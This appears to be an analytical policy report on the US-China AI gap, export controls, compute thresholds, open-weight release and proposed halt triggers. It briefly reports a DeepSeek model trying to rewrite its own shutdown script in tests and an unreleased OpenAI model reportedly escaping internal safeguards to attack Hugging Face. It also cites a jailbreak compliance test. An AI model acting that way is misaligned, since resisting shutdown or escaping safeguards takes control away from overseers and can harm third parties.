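| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |

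All the estimates in months fall short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic would like the American lead to be.

### How 2.7 percent and eight months can both be true

Elo ratings have no natural zero, so only the difference in points is meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions about which model voters prefer would stay the same, but the 39-point gap would shrink from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent when expressed as a percentage. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point gap means that voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time.

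On Epoch AI's index, a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to many months of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months earlier, scored about 145. The difference is less than 6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's score. But Epoch AI found that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, so the difference amounts to seven or eight months of progress.

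A gap in points converts to fewer months when progress is faster. Open models in 2026 lag by an average of four months, and the average gap is 8 points. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the leaders would have needed almost seven months to gain 8 points, so they have presumably been improving faster than before. If progress then slowed, the follower would take longer to make up the same gap. Negotiators who agreed to preserve "the present gap" would have to specify whether they meant points or months.

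The tests also measure different things. Two models can write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions while one fails far more often at long technical tasks. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. A dangerous capability is probably closer to a hard technical task than to a conversation, which makes CAISI's measure more relevant to a halt trigger than Arena's.

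Percentages from different sources cannot show a trend either. In June 2026, Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6 percent and called this a record low, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent, also the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Together with Stanford's 2.7 percent in March, these figures would imply that the gap more than doubled in three months and then halved. It is more likely that the sources measured it differently.

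### Why the order of arrival depends on the capability

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 vary greatly by subject. The table compares them with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two months before the evaluation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
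| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Expert scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

If the trigger had been a score of 95 percent in competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 would both have reached it by the spring of 2026, and a separate halt would have stopped the two countries at almost the same time. A trigger of 60 percent on the hacking challenges would have stopped only the United States. The mathematics scores may understate the gap between the models, because scores close to 100 percent leave little room for a stronger model to score higher.

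The lag can also differ widely within a single field. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only four months before it. By that test, China lagged less in hacking than in general ability. But Kimi K3, a stronger model overall, did badly when CAISI and AISI tested whether it could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. In 41 tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target system, whereas leading American models did so in 20, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

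CAISI described these results, which come from a small set of benchmarks, as preliminary, but a separate test by the security company Irregular is consistent with them. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long hacking sessions but solved none of the tasks in the hardest set.

Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 could rank third on a general index and still fail here. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder notes that the cyber results fit the allegation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company that trained on their answers would presumably copy less of this ability than of others. CAISI switched those safeguards off to measure the most the American models could do. A trigger should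 also measure models with their safeguards off, since the government or company that controls a model can remove them.

Biological weapons and automated AI research matter more for a halt trigger, but there is much less evidence on both. CAISI's five domains include neither, and Epoch AI's index gives no separate lag for them. DeepSeek V4 scored within 5 points of GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, which includes some biology, but a model that answers research questions may be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The gap was 34 points on PortBench, which involves the kind of sustained programming that AI research requires.

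If automated research resembles PortBench more than a mathematics contest, the United States would reach the recursive self-improvement trigger well before China. The larger US supply of compute would add to the lead, because AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments. Recursive self-improvement may therefore be the trigger that the two countries would reach furthest apart in time, as well as the one that both governments have most reason to fear. This inference rests on indirect tests, and a direct measurement could overturn it.

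The choice of test would also give companies conflicting incentives. A company selling a model wants to publish the benchmarks on which the model looks strongest, as DeepSeek did, but under a separate halt it would want the model to look too weak to meet the trigger.

### Models that outsiders have not tested

Almost all of these comparisons use released models, while a halt trigger would have to apply to whatever a company has in its laboratory. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a comment on an internet forum, puts the true gap at about six months, although release dates suggest less than two. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index in April 2026, just above the 53 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within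 a couple of weeks of finishing it.

The estimate is informal and includes a guess about Moonshot's schedule. If it is right, a trigger based on released models would take effect about four months late for the leader. China's negotiators might accept such a trigger believing that the two countries were nearly level, and learn otherwise when training resumed. A Chinese laboratory could also keep a strong model private, and the published figures would then exaggerate the American lead.

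Even public models are hard to score precisely. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153 points, almost a year of progress at 14 points a year. An index this imprecise can show who is ahead on average, but it could not settle a dispute about whether one model had crossed a capability threshold in a particular month.

### Chips, export controls and Chinese supply

The American advantage over China is much larger in compute, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips are providing more than 25 times as much AI compute in 2026 as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. That ratio shows how much Huawei would have to grow before it could replace Nvidia, but it does not compare the two countries directly, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also buy from other domestic suppliers, such as Alibaba's chip unit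 T-Head.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. President Trump partly reversed this after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, saying he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, an Nvidia processor that can train and run advanced models. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Beijing had also been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so China's chip shortage is partly its own choice.

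Chinese developers had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from using such remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of compute. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

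The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H200 chips would reach it. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. Under the limit, a Chinese company could still train a model the size of those from early 2025, but not a much larger one in a reasonable time.

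Several Chinese companies expect delays. Moonshot relied on foreign data centres for the vast majority of its Nvidia chips, according to Parekh, and has cancelled a planned $150 million deal for compute in Indonesia. If it loses foreign access entirely, it expects to go 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has announced a delay to its next model, and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and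 return to its previous pace in 2028.

These are forecasts made within days or weeks of the change. Some come from anonymous insiders, and companies that want the controls lifted have a reason to stress the damage. Still, even before the new chip rule, DeepSeek's researchers expected the lag to reach nine months if distillation became impossible.

A longer lag makes both kinds of halt more unequal. If the lag were nine months instead of three to six, the United States would have to wait nine months under a separate halt, and China would have to stay nine months behind under a joint one. Each new American restriction thus gives Washington more reason to insist on a joint halt and Beijing more reason to refuse one.

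### What a halt would do to the compute gap

The first cost of a halt is idle equipment, and the leader would bear most of it. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 processors cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to a price index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, the owner of 100,000 idle processors would forgo about $6.3 billion in rent a year. If China had a ninth as many chips as the leader and both countries idled the same share, China would forgo about $0.7 billion a year.

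The real loss would be smaller, because most chips that train models can also run them for customers. After the November rule, Asian data centres started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the B300 rental price fell 7 percent from its level at the end of October. A training halt would free far more chips at once and presumably push prices down further. Chinese companies would find a use for their freed chips more easily, since they already have too few to serve their customers.

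Scarce compute can delay the follower, but it also pushes the follower towards methods that need less of it. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although the difference ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. If the halt allows research to continue, more of this work will happen while large training runs are paused.

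More efficient methods would shorten the leader's wait under a separate halt, because the follower would reach the trigger sooner. They would also make cheating easier, since a secret training run would need fewer chips and less electricity. But the follower could not keep the whole benefit. If the methods became public, the leader could apply them to nine times as much hardware when training resumed.

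The stock of chips would keep growing during a halt, and each country's position at the restart would depend on who received the new ones. Suppose that the United States starts a one-year halt with 9 units of compute and China with 1, and that their combined stock grows 2.5-fold to 25 units. This growth rate is an assumption, and it is slower than the doubling every six months in Gan's model. If the two countries receive new chips in the same proportion as before, the United States ends with 22.5 units and China with 2.5. The ratio is still nine to one, but the difference has grown from 8 units to 20. If the new chips split 25 to 1, like the output of Nvidia and Huawei, the United States ends with about 23.4 units and China with 1.6, a ratio of about 15 to one.

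Many of these chips would arrive without a halt too, but during a halt neither country could use them to train better models. When the halt ended, both could immediately start much larger training runs. China could therefore enter a halt eight months behind and resume training with relatively fewer chips than before.

A long enough halt could have the opposite effect by giving Chinese chip-makers time to catch up. If Huawei's output grew fivefold a year while Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would halve every year, falling from 25 to one to about six to one after two years and reaching parity after roughly four and a half. These rates are only illustrative, and Huawei would have to sustain its growth without the best foreign chip-making equipment. At these rates, a halt of a year or two would favour the United States in compute, while one lasting decades, which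 Scher and colleagues consider possible, could remove the American advantage altogether.

American officials who worry about Chinese chip-making would therefore want a short halt, or continued controls on equipment during a long one. Chinese officials could tolerate a long halt more easily than a short one if the restart date did not depend on Washington alone.

### Capability triggers and compute thresholds

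Governments could base the trigger on compute instead of measured capability, so that a country must stop once it has trained a model using more than a certain number of operations. This rule would be easier to check, but the two countries would reach the limit in a different order, as Epoch AI's estimates for past models show.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI index |
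|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 appeared within a month of each other and had almost the same score, but Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute. A capability trigger just below their level would have applied to both. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped xAI while DeepSeek was at 4 percent of the limit. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but it is confident in its figure for DeepSeek-R1 and considers its figure for Grok 3 likely. The difference between those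 two models is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

A compute threshold that applied to each country separately could therefore make the leader wait much longer than a capability trigger would. Grok 3 crossed 10^26 operations in February 2025. If the largest Chinese training runs grew 2.5-fold a year from Qwen3-Max's level, they would cross it in about October 2027. The United States would have waited 32 months, compared with about eight under a capability trigger, going by CAISI's estimate of the lag. Chinese models could become more capable than the halted American ones well before then, as better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

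The United States would probably reject such a rule, and not only for selfish reasons. A threshold that left China free to build a dangerous model with less compute would not prevent the danger that justified the halt. The threshold could also affect American companies unevenly. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 3 with about a fifth of the compute, so a limit of 10^26 would have stopped Grok 3 while allowing the more capable GPT-5.

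If both countries had to stop as soon as either one crossed the compute threshold, China would be at a disadvantage. A single large American training run could halt Chinese developers whose biggest models had used a small fraction of the permitted compute, even if the American model was mediocre. An American company could trigger the halt at any time by spending enough on training, without building anything dangerous.

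Lowering the threshold to the 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would remove much of the difference in timing, because every model in the table exceeds it. But a cap on each run does not limit the number of runs, so the United States could use its larger stock of chips to carry out about nine experiments below the threshold for every one in China. A cap on each country's total training compute would remove that advantage, but the United States would have to give up far more.

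Either kind of cap also needs a rule about what counts as one site or one run, because a company could split a large training job between several buildings. The November export rule counts "linked data centers" together, which are sites networked to share work and data as a single system. The United States wrote that definition by itself and applies it to Chinese customers. Under a compute-based halt, Chinese inspectors would have to apply a similar definition to the much larger networks of American cloud companies.

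## Open-weight release and what a trigger would do to it

A halt trigger that also banned publishing model weights would mainly restrict Chinese developers. How much they would lose depends on whether they keep publishing their best models.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 11 days after announcing the model, according to Chang's (2026) *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Moonshot (月之暗面) calls K3 its most capable model in its announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*. It also published a technical report and some of the software it used for training. JPMorgan, quoted in Qi's (2026) *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, put K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier and noted that both were free to download.

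On 13 August, Alibaba published the weights of a flagship "Max" model for the first time, and DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro, 吕 (2026) reported in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These companies publish a model's weights but usually keep the training data and code private. The licences can also require payment. For example, a company that sells access to K3 and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate contract with Moonshot, which can claim up to 30 percent of the revenue.

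Some American companies publish weights too. Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, in August and promised to release the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. xAI has published older models such as Grok-2.5 but sells Grok 4.6 only as a service. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier models closed.

### Signs that Chinese companies may hold back their best models

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) described Chinese laboratories as moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. This fitted Alibaba, whose Max models were still closed at the time, but the releases of July and August moved toward open weights. As of early December there is no general Chinese retreat from open weights, although outsiders do not know what the companies have not released.

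However, China faces pressure to close its models. Chinese officials discussed limits on foreign access to the best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026), expects that China may come to judge the strongest models too dangerous to publish. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both open source and for security and control in his July speech in Shanghai, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

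A draft revision of China's export-control list, published in October, leans towards openness. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised automatic permits for companies that make AI technology open source (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). But the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that helps AI find software vulnerabilities.

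DeepSeek went further on 3 December with a policy on which of its models it will publish, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available to customers.

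| Tier | Ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, safety measures, tests without safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a documented margin between the model and a critical danger threshold |

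These tiers depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next release may drop from L2 to L1 and need less scrutiny. A stronger American product likewise raises the L3 line. If American companies stopped at a trigger while DeepSeek continued, the L3 line would stop rising and DeepSeek's models would eventually reach it. An American halt could put DeepSeek's strictest rule into effect without any Chinese commitment. Washington could hardly rely on this, because DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis.

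### Nobody can recall published weights

A company that finds one of its closed models too dangerous can quickly switch it off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it shut both models down worldwide. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) reports that they stayed off for 18 days.

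Moonshot could not do the same with K3, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can go on running them. The download also doesn't include the filters that a company places around a model on its servers. Concordia AI found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without these filters and 12 percent of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

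Outsiders can also make a published model stronger. The American company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. A model could therefore pass a test on the day of release and set off the trigger months later, after someone else trains it further.

A trigger for open models would need a safety margin, because outsiders can improve a model after it is published. In the earlier example, the trigger is 110 points and each country gains 2 points a month. Suppose outsiders can add 5 points to a published model. A closed company could work up to 110, but an open publisher would have to stop publishing at 105, two and a half months sooner. With one threshold for both, negotiators would have to choose between acting too late for open models and acting needlessly early for closed ones.

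The size of the best open models limits who can misuse them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors. That is far beyond a home computer, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines. Recall isn't certain for closed models either, since a stolen copy would be as permanent as a published one.

### A crossing that only its owner can see

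American evaluators can download a Chinese open model, remove its safeguards and test it indefinitely without permission, but Chinese evaluators cannot do this with the strongest American models. Shen notes that Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected American organisations when it announced the model in April. The Commerce Department's June order would have shut Chinese testers out of Fable 5 as well.

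Even a halt inside a closed laboratory is hard for outsiders to see. The public learned from OpenAI's own post on 18 November that the company had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

Under a separate halt, Washington could check for itself whether a published Chinese model had reached the trigger, while Beijing would depend on American companies that have a reason to hide that their models had reached it. Under a joint halt, China would have to stop because of a test result it could not reproduce. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume the worst. Beijing would have more reason to do so, because it would know less about American models than Washington would know about Chinese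 ones.

If a trigger barred open-weight release, the United States would lose most of its ability to examine Chinese models near the threshold. The weights would stay on company servers, and Washington would need inspectors to learn what it can now learn by downloading them. The two governments could instead have companies give unpublished weights to a small group of trusted evaluators. Moonshot would give up little, since it would have published its weights anyway, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's weights are among their most valuable secrets.

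### Why Chinese companies publish, and what a ban would take from them

Open weights have won Chinese companies many users abroad. 吕 writes that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in a spring 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, overtaking American ones for the first time. According to China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), they also account for more than half of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service offering many firms' models. Customers who compare models there are probably more sensitive to price than most. Anthropic maintains that businesses still adopt Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones.

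Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that some American companies run Chinese models despite disliking it, because the models cost 5 percent as much. The discount on DeepSeek's own service has shrunk. When V4 Pro launched in August, DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million tokens, or word fragments, of output, against $6 for Grok 4.6. Four days later it raised the price at busy hours from 6 yuan to 27 yuan (nearly $4).

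Foreign customers also like having a model that no supplier can take away. Edelman found European officials anxious that Washington might cut off American AI services, and the June shutdown gave them a concrete example. 王, in a commentary that strongly favours open models, links the same fear to decisions by Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters to build on Chinese open models. A closed model is safer under a halt trigger because someone can switch it off, but that also gives customers a reason to avoid it.

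Releasing the weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Moonshot does not need enough processors to serve every foreign user if other firms run K3 on their own, and its licence lets it seek a share of the larger firms' revenue. The Chinese government supports open release because it wants Chinese technology to spread, and its planned automatic permits would require little paperwork.

If a trigger barred the release of open weights, Moonshot could still sell access to its next model from its own servers, but it would have to find the chips to run it and would lose the licence fees that other hosts might have paid. Its foreign customers would again depend on a supplier who could cut them off, this time a Chinese one, and many might prefer to stay with the last model they had downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their frontier weights, so a ban on publishing them would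 not change what they do, but it would hold back their cheapest competitors.

Some American companies would lose as well. Meta would have to reverse its return to open models. China Daily reports that nearly 200 American start-ups warned the White House that restrictions on Chinese open models would cripple hundreds of AI businesses. A ban on new open releases would leave these start-ups with the models already published, which would fall further behind closed, hosted models if those could still improve.

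### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton formalised it about a decade ago, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so an outside company that wants to distil the model sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

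Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts that evade its access bans, and calls it industrial espionage. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The White House has published a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. The memo and the bill are not evidence that the accusation is true, and Anthropic's essay does not break the accounts down by company. The essay does cite a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building one's own training data.

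The statements attributed to DeepSeek's researchers and Z.ai about delays when distillation becomes harder are more persuasive because they run against the companies' interests. They suggest that distillation speeds up Chinese progress but do not show how much of the distillation involved fraud.

In China Daily, the columnist Li Yang replies that distillation is standard practice in both countries, and that Washington has published no evidence of Chinese companies illegally extracting model weights or data. The second argument partly misses the accusation, because distillation doesn't require stolen weights. Li's stronger point is that Americans learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, reportedly built on DeepSeek's architecture, and Li complains that people call this engineering when Americans do it and theft when the Chinese do.

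DeepSeek permits others to use the work it publishes, whereas the accounts Anthropic describes evaded the company's controls. But a Chinese reader may fairly ask why a company should be able to sell answers and forbid its customers to learn from them.

Distillation ties the follower's progress to what the leader releases, because a company can distil only from models it can query. If a halt trigger led the leader to stop improving its public models, the follower could catch up with them by copying but would need its own research to go beyond them.

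Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader can be adapted to show how much this matters. In the earlier example, a follower that starts at 94 points, gains 0.4 a month from its own research and also learns from the leader needs about 16 months to reach a leader halted at 110. Suppose instead that all the learning comes from distillation and that the leader's best public model scores 104. The follower then needs about 12.5 months to reach 104 and another 15 to gain the last 6 points through its own research alone. Withholding three months' worth of progress would therefore let the leader delay the follower by almost a year.

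Chinese companies would slow down once American open-weight releases stopped improving. The United States would therefore lose less from a separate halt than if China kept a steady pace, and China would give up less by joining a joint halt. In the example, the follower's speed falls at once from 2 points a month to 1.4 and continues down towards 0.4. The real effect would be smaller, since Chinese companies also learn from published research and from one another's open models.

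Distillation also makes closed models harder to recall. If a Chinese company copies an ability from an American model and publishes the resulting model, switching off the original doesn't remove that ability from circulation. Safeguards on the public American models probably limit such leaks.

### Safety rule or protection for American sellers

Amodei has called open-weight models a public good and denies ever proposing to ban them. But in a July letter, according to China Daily's summary, he argued that they are unusually easy to misuse, that nobody can withdraw them, and that they help China get round American limits on hardware. The last complaint is about competition, which gives some support to Li's charge that Amodei is using security to protect the business of selling closed models.

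The evidence that Chinese open models are more dangerous is mixed. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. This gap matters for casual misuse, but a determined user can remove the safeguards from any open model. Without safeguards, the closed American models are more capable of cyberattacks, as K3's poor results in the American and British hacking tests showed.

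An open model is therefore more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, but the most capable models are closed. They can also do harm before outsiders know they exist. Li describes an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model reportedly escaped its internal safeguards and carried out thousands of automated operations against Hugging Face. Safeguards in several closed models blocked requests to help analyse the attack, and investigators finished the analysis with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. The account comes from an opinion column in a state newspaper, but the argument that defenders benefit from models they can run freely is sound, and DeepSeek also makes it.

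Commercial interest explains positions on both sides of the debate on open weights. More than two dozen American technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter in July in favour of them, and Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, so its support is as self-interested as Anthropic's doubts.

DeepSeek's policy is better evidence that the danger is real, because the company has accepted that it may have to withhold the weights of its best models even though it has no reason to protect American sellers. However, DeepSeek might also earn more by charging for them. 刘 cautions that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

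How far safety justifies a ban on release depends on which capability the two governments fear. If they fear help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, publication gives that capability to people whom no treaty binds, so an agreement that allowed it would fail at its main purpose. The danger from recursive self-improvement begins inside a laboratory with a very large supply of compute, whether or not the laboratory publishes anything. Publication could give other well-equipped developers the same start, but the process would most likely begin in a closed American company. A trigger for recursive self-improvement that barred release but let such a company keep using its models for research would end China's open-weight strategy and leave the greatest danger in place.

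## Experiments on shared danger, unequal stakes and offers from a rival

A Chinese official who turned down an American halt trigger might object to its terms or distrust anything Washington proposed. The refusal would look the same either way. Experiments can test each reason separately. In some, anonymous strangers with unequal wealth must pay to prevent a shared loss. In others, researchers attribute the same proposal to different authors and ask people to judge it.

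### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues divided 240 students in Magdeburg into groups of six. Each student had €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the group had a 50 percent chance of losing all their remaining money.

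A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from every player. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players began making their own choices with €28 and the "rich" with €40. By then, every group's shared account held €36. In half of the groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay, but the announcements were not binding.

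| Groups that reached the target | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Without announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are so small that, if inequality had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five successes versus two about 35 percent of the time. Other experiments with unequal players have had mixed results. In some, inequality made no significant difference or was even associated with more cooperation.

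The payoffs show why inequality could do harm. If everyone pays €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group just reaches its target and a rich player ends with €26. If nobody pays, a rich player can expect €20. A poor player can expect €14 in both cases, and so gains nothing from averting the disaster on those terms. If the rich pay €20 each and the poor €8, everyone ends with €20, but the rich gain nothing. Rich and poor both do better than gambling only if they agree on a split between these two. Like the poor player, a follower offered a joint halt could gain nothing from the terms, however much it feared the catastrophe.

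In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players paid about €20 each over the whole game. In those that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups already paid more in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues call these early signals decisive. But the experiment randomly assigned players' wealth and not their generosity, and a large early payment brings the target closer even if no one responds to it.

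Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more. The computer had decided who was rich, so the players' positions in the game were enough to make them disagree about fairness. American and Chinese negotiators could likewise disagree sincerely about what makes a halt fair.

Talking seemed to help. Groups with unequal wealth mostly kept their promises, paying an average of €31.80 in the last three rounds after pledging €32.60. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results in a similar game, even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on players set on free riding. Talks between Washington and Beijing might therefore help if both governments want a halt, but they would not stop a government that intended to cheat.

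The game is easier than a halt in one respect. The account needed €120, and it didn't matter who paid. But if an American company stops training for twice as long, a dangerous Chinese training run becomes no safer. The leader could not make up for the follower's absence by halting longer, so it would have to compensate the follower in some other way, for example with chips or a favourable restart date.

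### Games with only two players

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, studied more than 1,600 students in Beijing, in pairs and in groups of four. In the simplest threshold game, two players have 48 tokens between them each round, and each earns another 20 if they contribute at least 24 in total. Pairs reached the threshold significantly less often when one player had 36 tokens and the other 12 than when each had 24.

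The unequal players have two obvious ways to divide the cost. If each pays 12 tokens, the richer player ends the round with 44 and the poorer one with 20. If each pays half of their tokens, they end with 38 and 26. Both players do better under either arrangement than if they pay nothing, which leaves them with 36 and 12, but each has a reason to hold out for the arrangement that gives them more. Fearon described the same problem in bargaining between states.

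Unequal pairs failed most often in the early rounds, when many pairs together paid too much or too little. Groups of four had difficulty throughout the game. Two governments would not get 20 practice rounds before a halt, so the early failures are probably the better guide to how they would behave. However, unlike the students, governments can talk to each other.

Inequality can also help cooperation. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds of a game without a threshold. The game multiplied each player's payment into a common pool, which the two players split equally. Payments from more productive players were multiplied by a larger factor. Pairs earned most when the more productive player was also richer. When the richer player was less productive, cooperation quickly broke down.

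Their mathematics also shows when inequality becomes too great for full cooperation. Suppose the richer player receives *E* tokens a round, the poorer one receives *e*, and the game multiplies every contribution by 1.6. If both contribute everything, each gets back 0.8 × (*E* + *e*). The richer player could keep *E* by ending cooperation altogether, so full cooperation is worthwhile for that player only if *E* is at most four times *e*. If the richer player's multiplier is 1.9 and the poorer one's is 1.3, the limit rises to 13 times *e*. Both limits assume that the players expect the game to continue indefinitely.

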